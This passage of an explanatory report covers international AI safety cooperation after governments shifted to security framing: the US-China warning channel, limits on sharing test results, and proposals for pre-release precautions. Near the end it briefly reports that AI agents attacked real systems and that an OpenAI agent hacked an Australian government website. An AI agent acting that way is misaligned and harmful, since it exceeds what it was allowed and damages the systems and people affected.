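Secrecy is an obstacle too, because a warning about an agent reveals some of what it can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information. Security officials have long experience deciding what to tell an adversary, so they may handle this better than the scientists who ran the earlier safety meetings.

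Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argues that the talks should next move beyond emergencies to what developers must do before they release a system. That would deal with the causes of incidents, but Washington would have to ask Chinese companies for precautions it does not require of its own. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices is a more likely first step, and much of the material is already public in the network's guide.

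### Losses and gains

The shift to security did the most harm to the open exchange of findings. CAISI now publishes few test results, and for a time even Britain could not examine some new American models. Governments also make fewer large joint declarations about catastrophic risk, though French and Indian priorities explain much of that.

The 2025 shift did little damage to the partnership between the British and American institutes, or to technical work on methods, which continued in the network under a new name. Both depend on specialists who need the same measurements regardless of what ministers call them.

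Allies now find it easier to test a rival's models together. Washington and Beijing also seem to find it easier to discuss runaway agents, hacking and AI in war, subjects that Trump's officials can present as defence rather than regulation. The security language may explain only part of this, because the talks sped up after a summer in which agents attacked real systems, which would also have alarmed a government that still spoke of safety.

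Cooperation has grown only among a few powerful states. The channel that Trump and Xi announced connects only the US and China, so Australia would not have received a warning through it about the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website.
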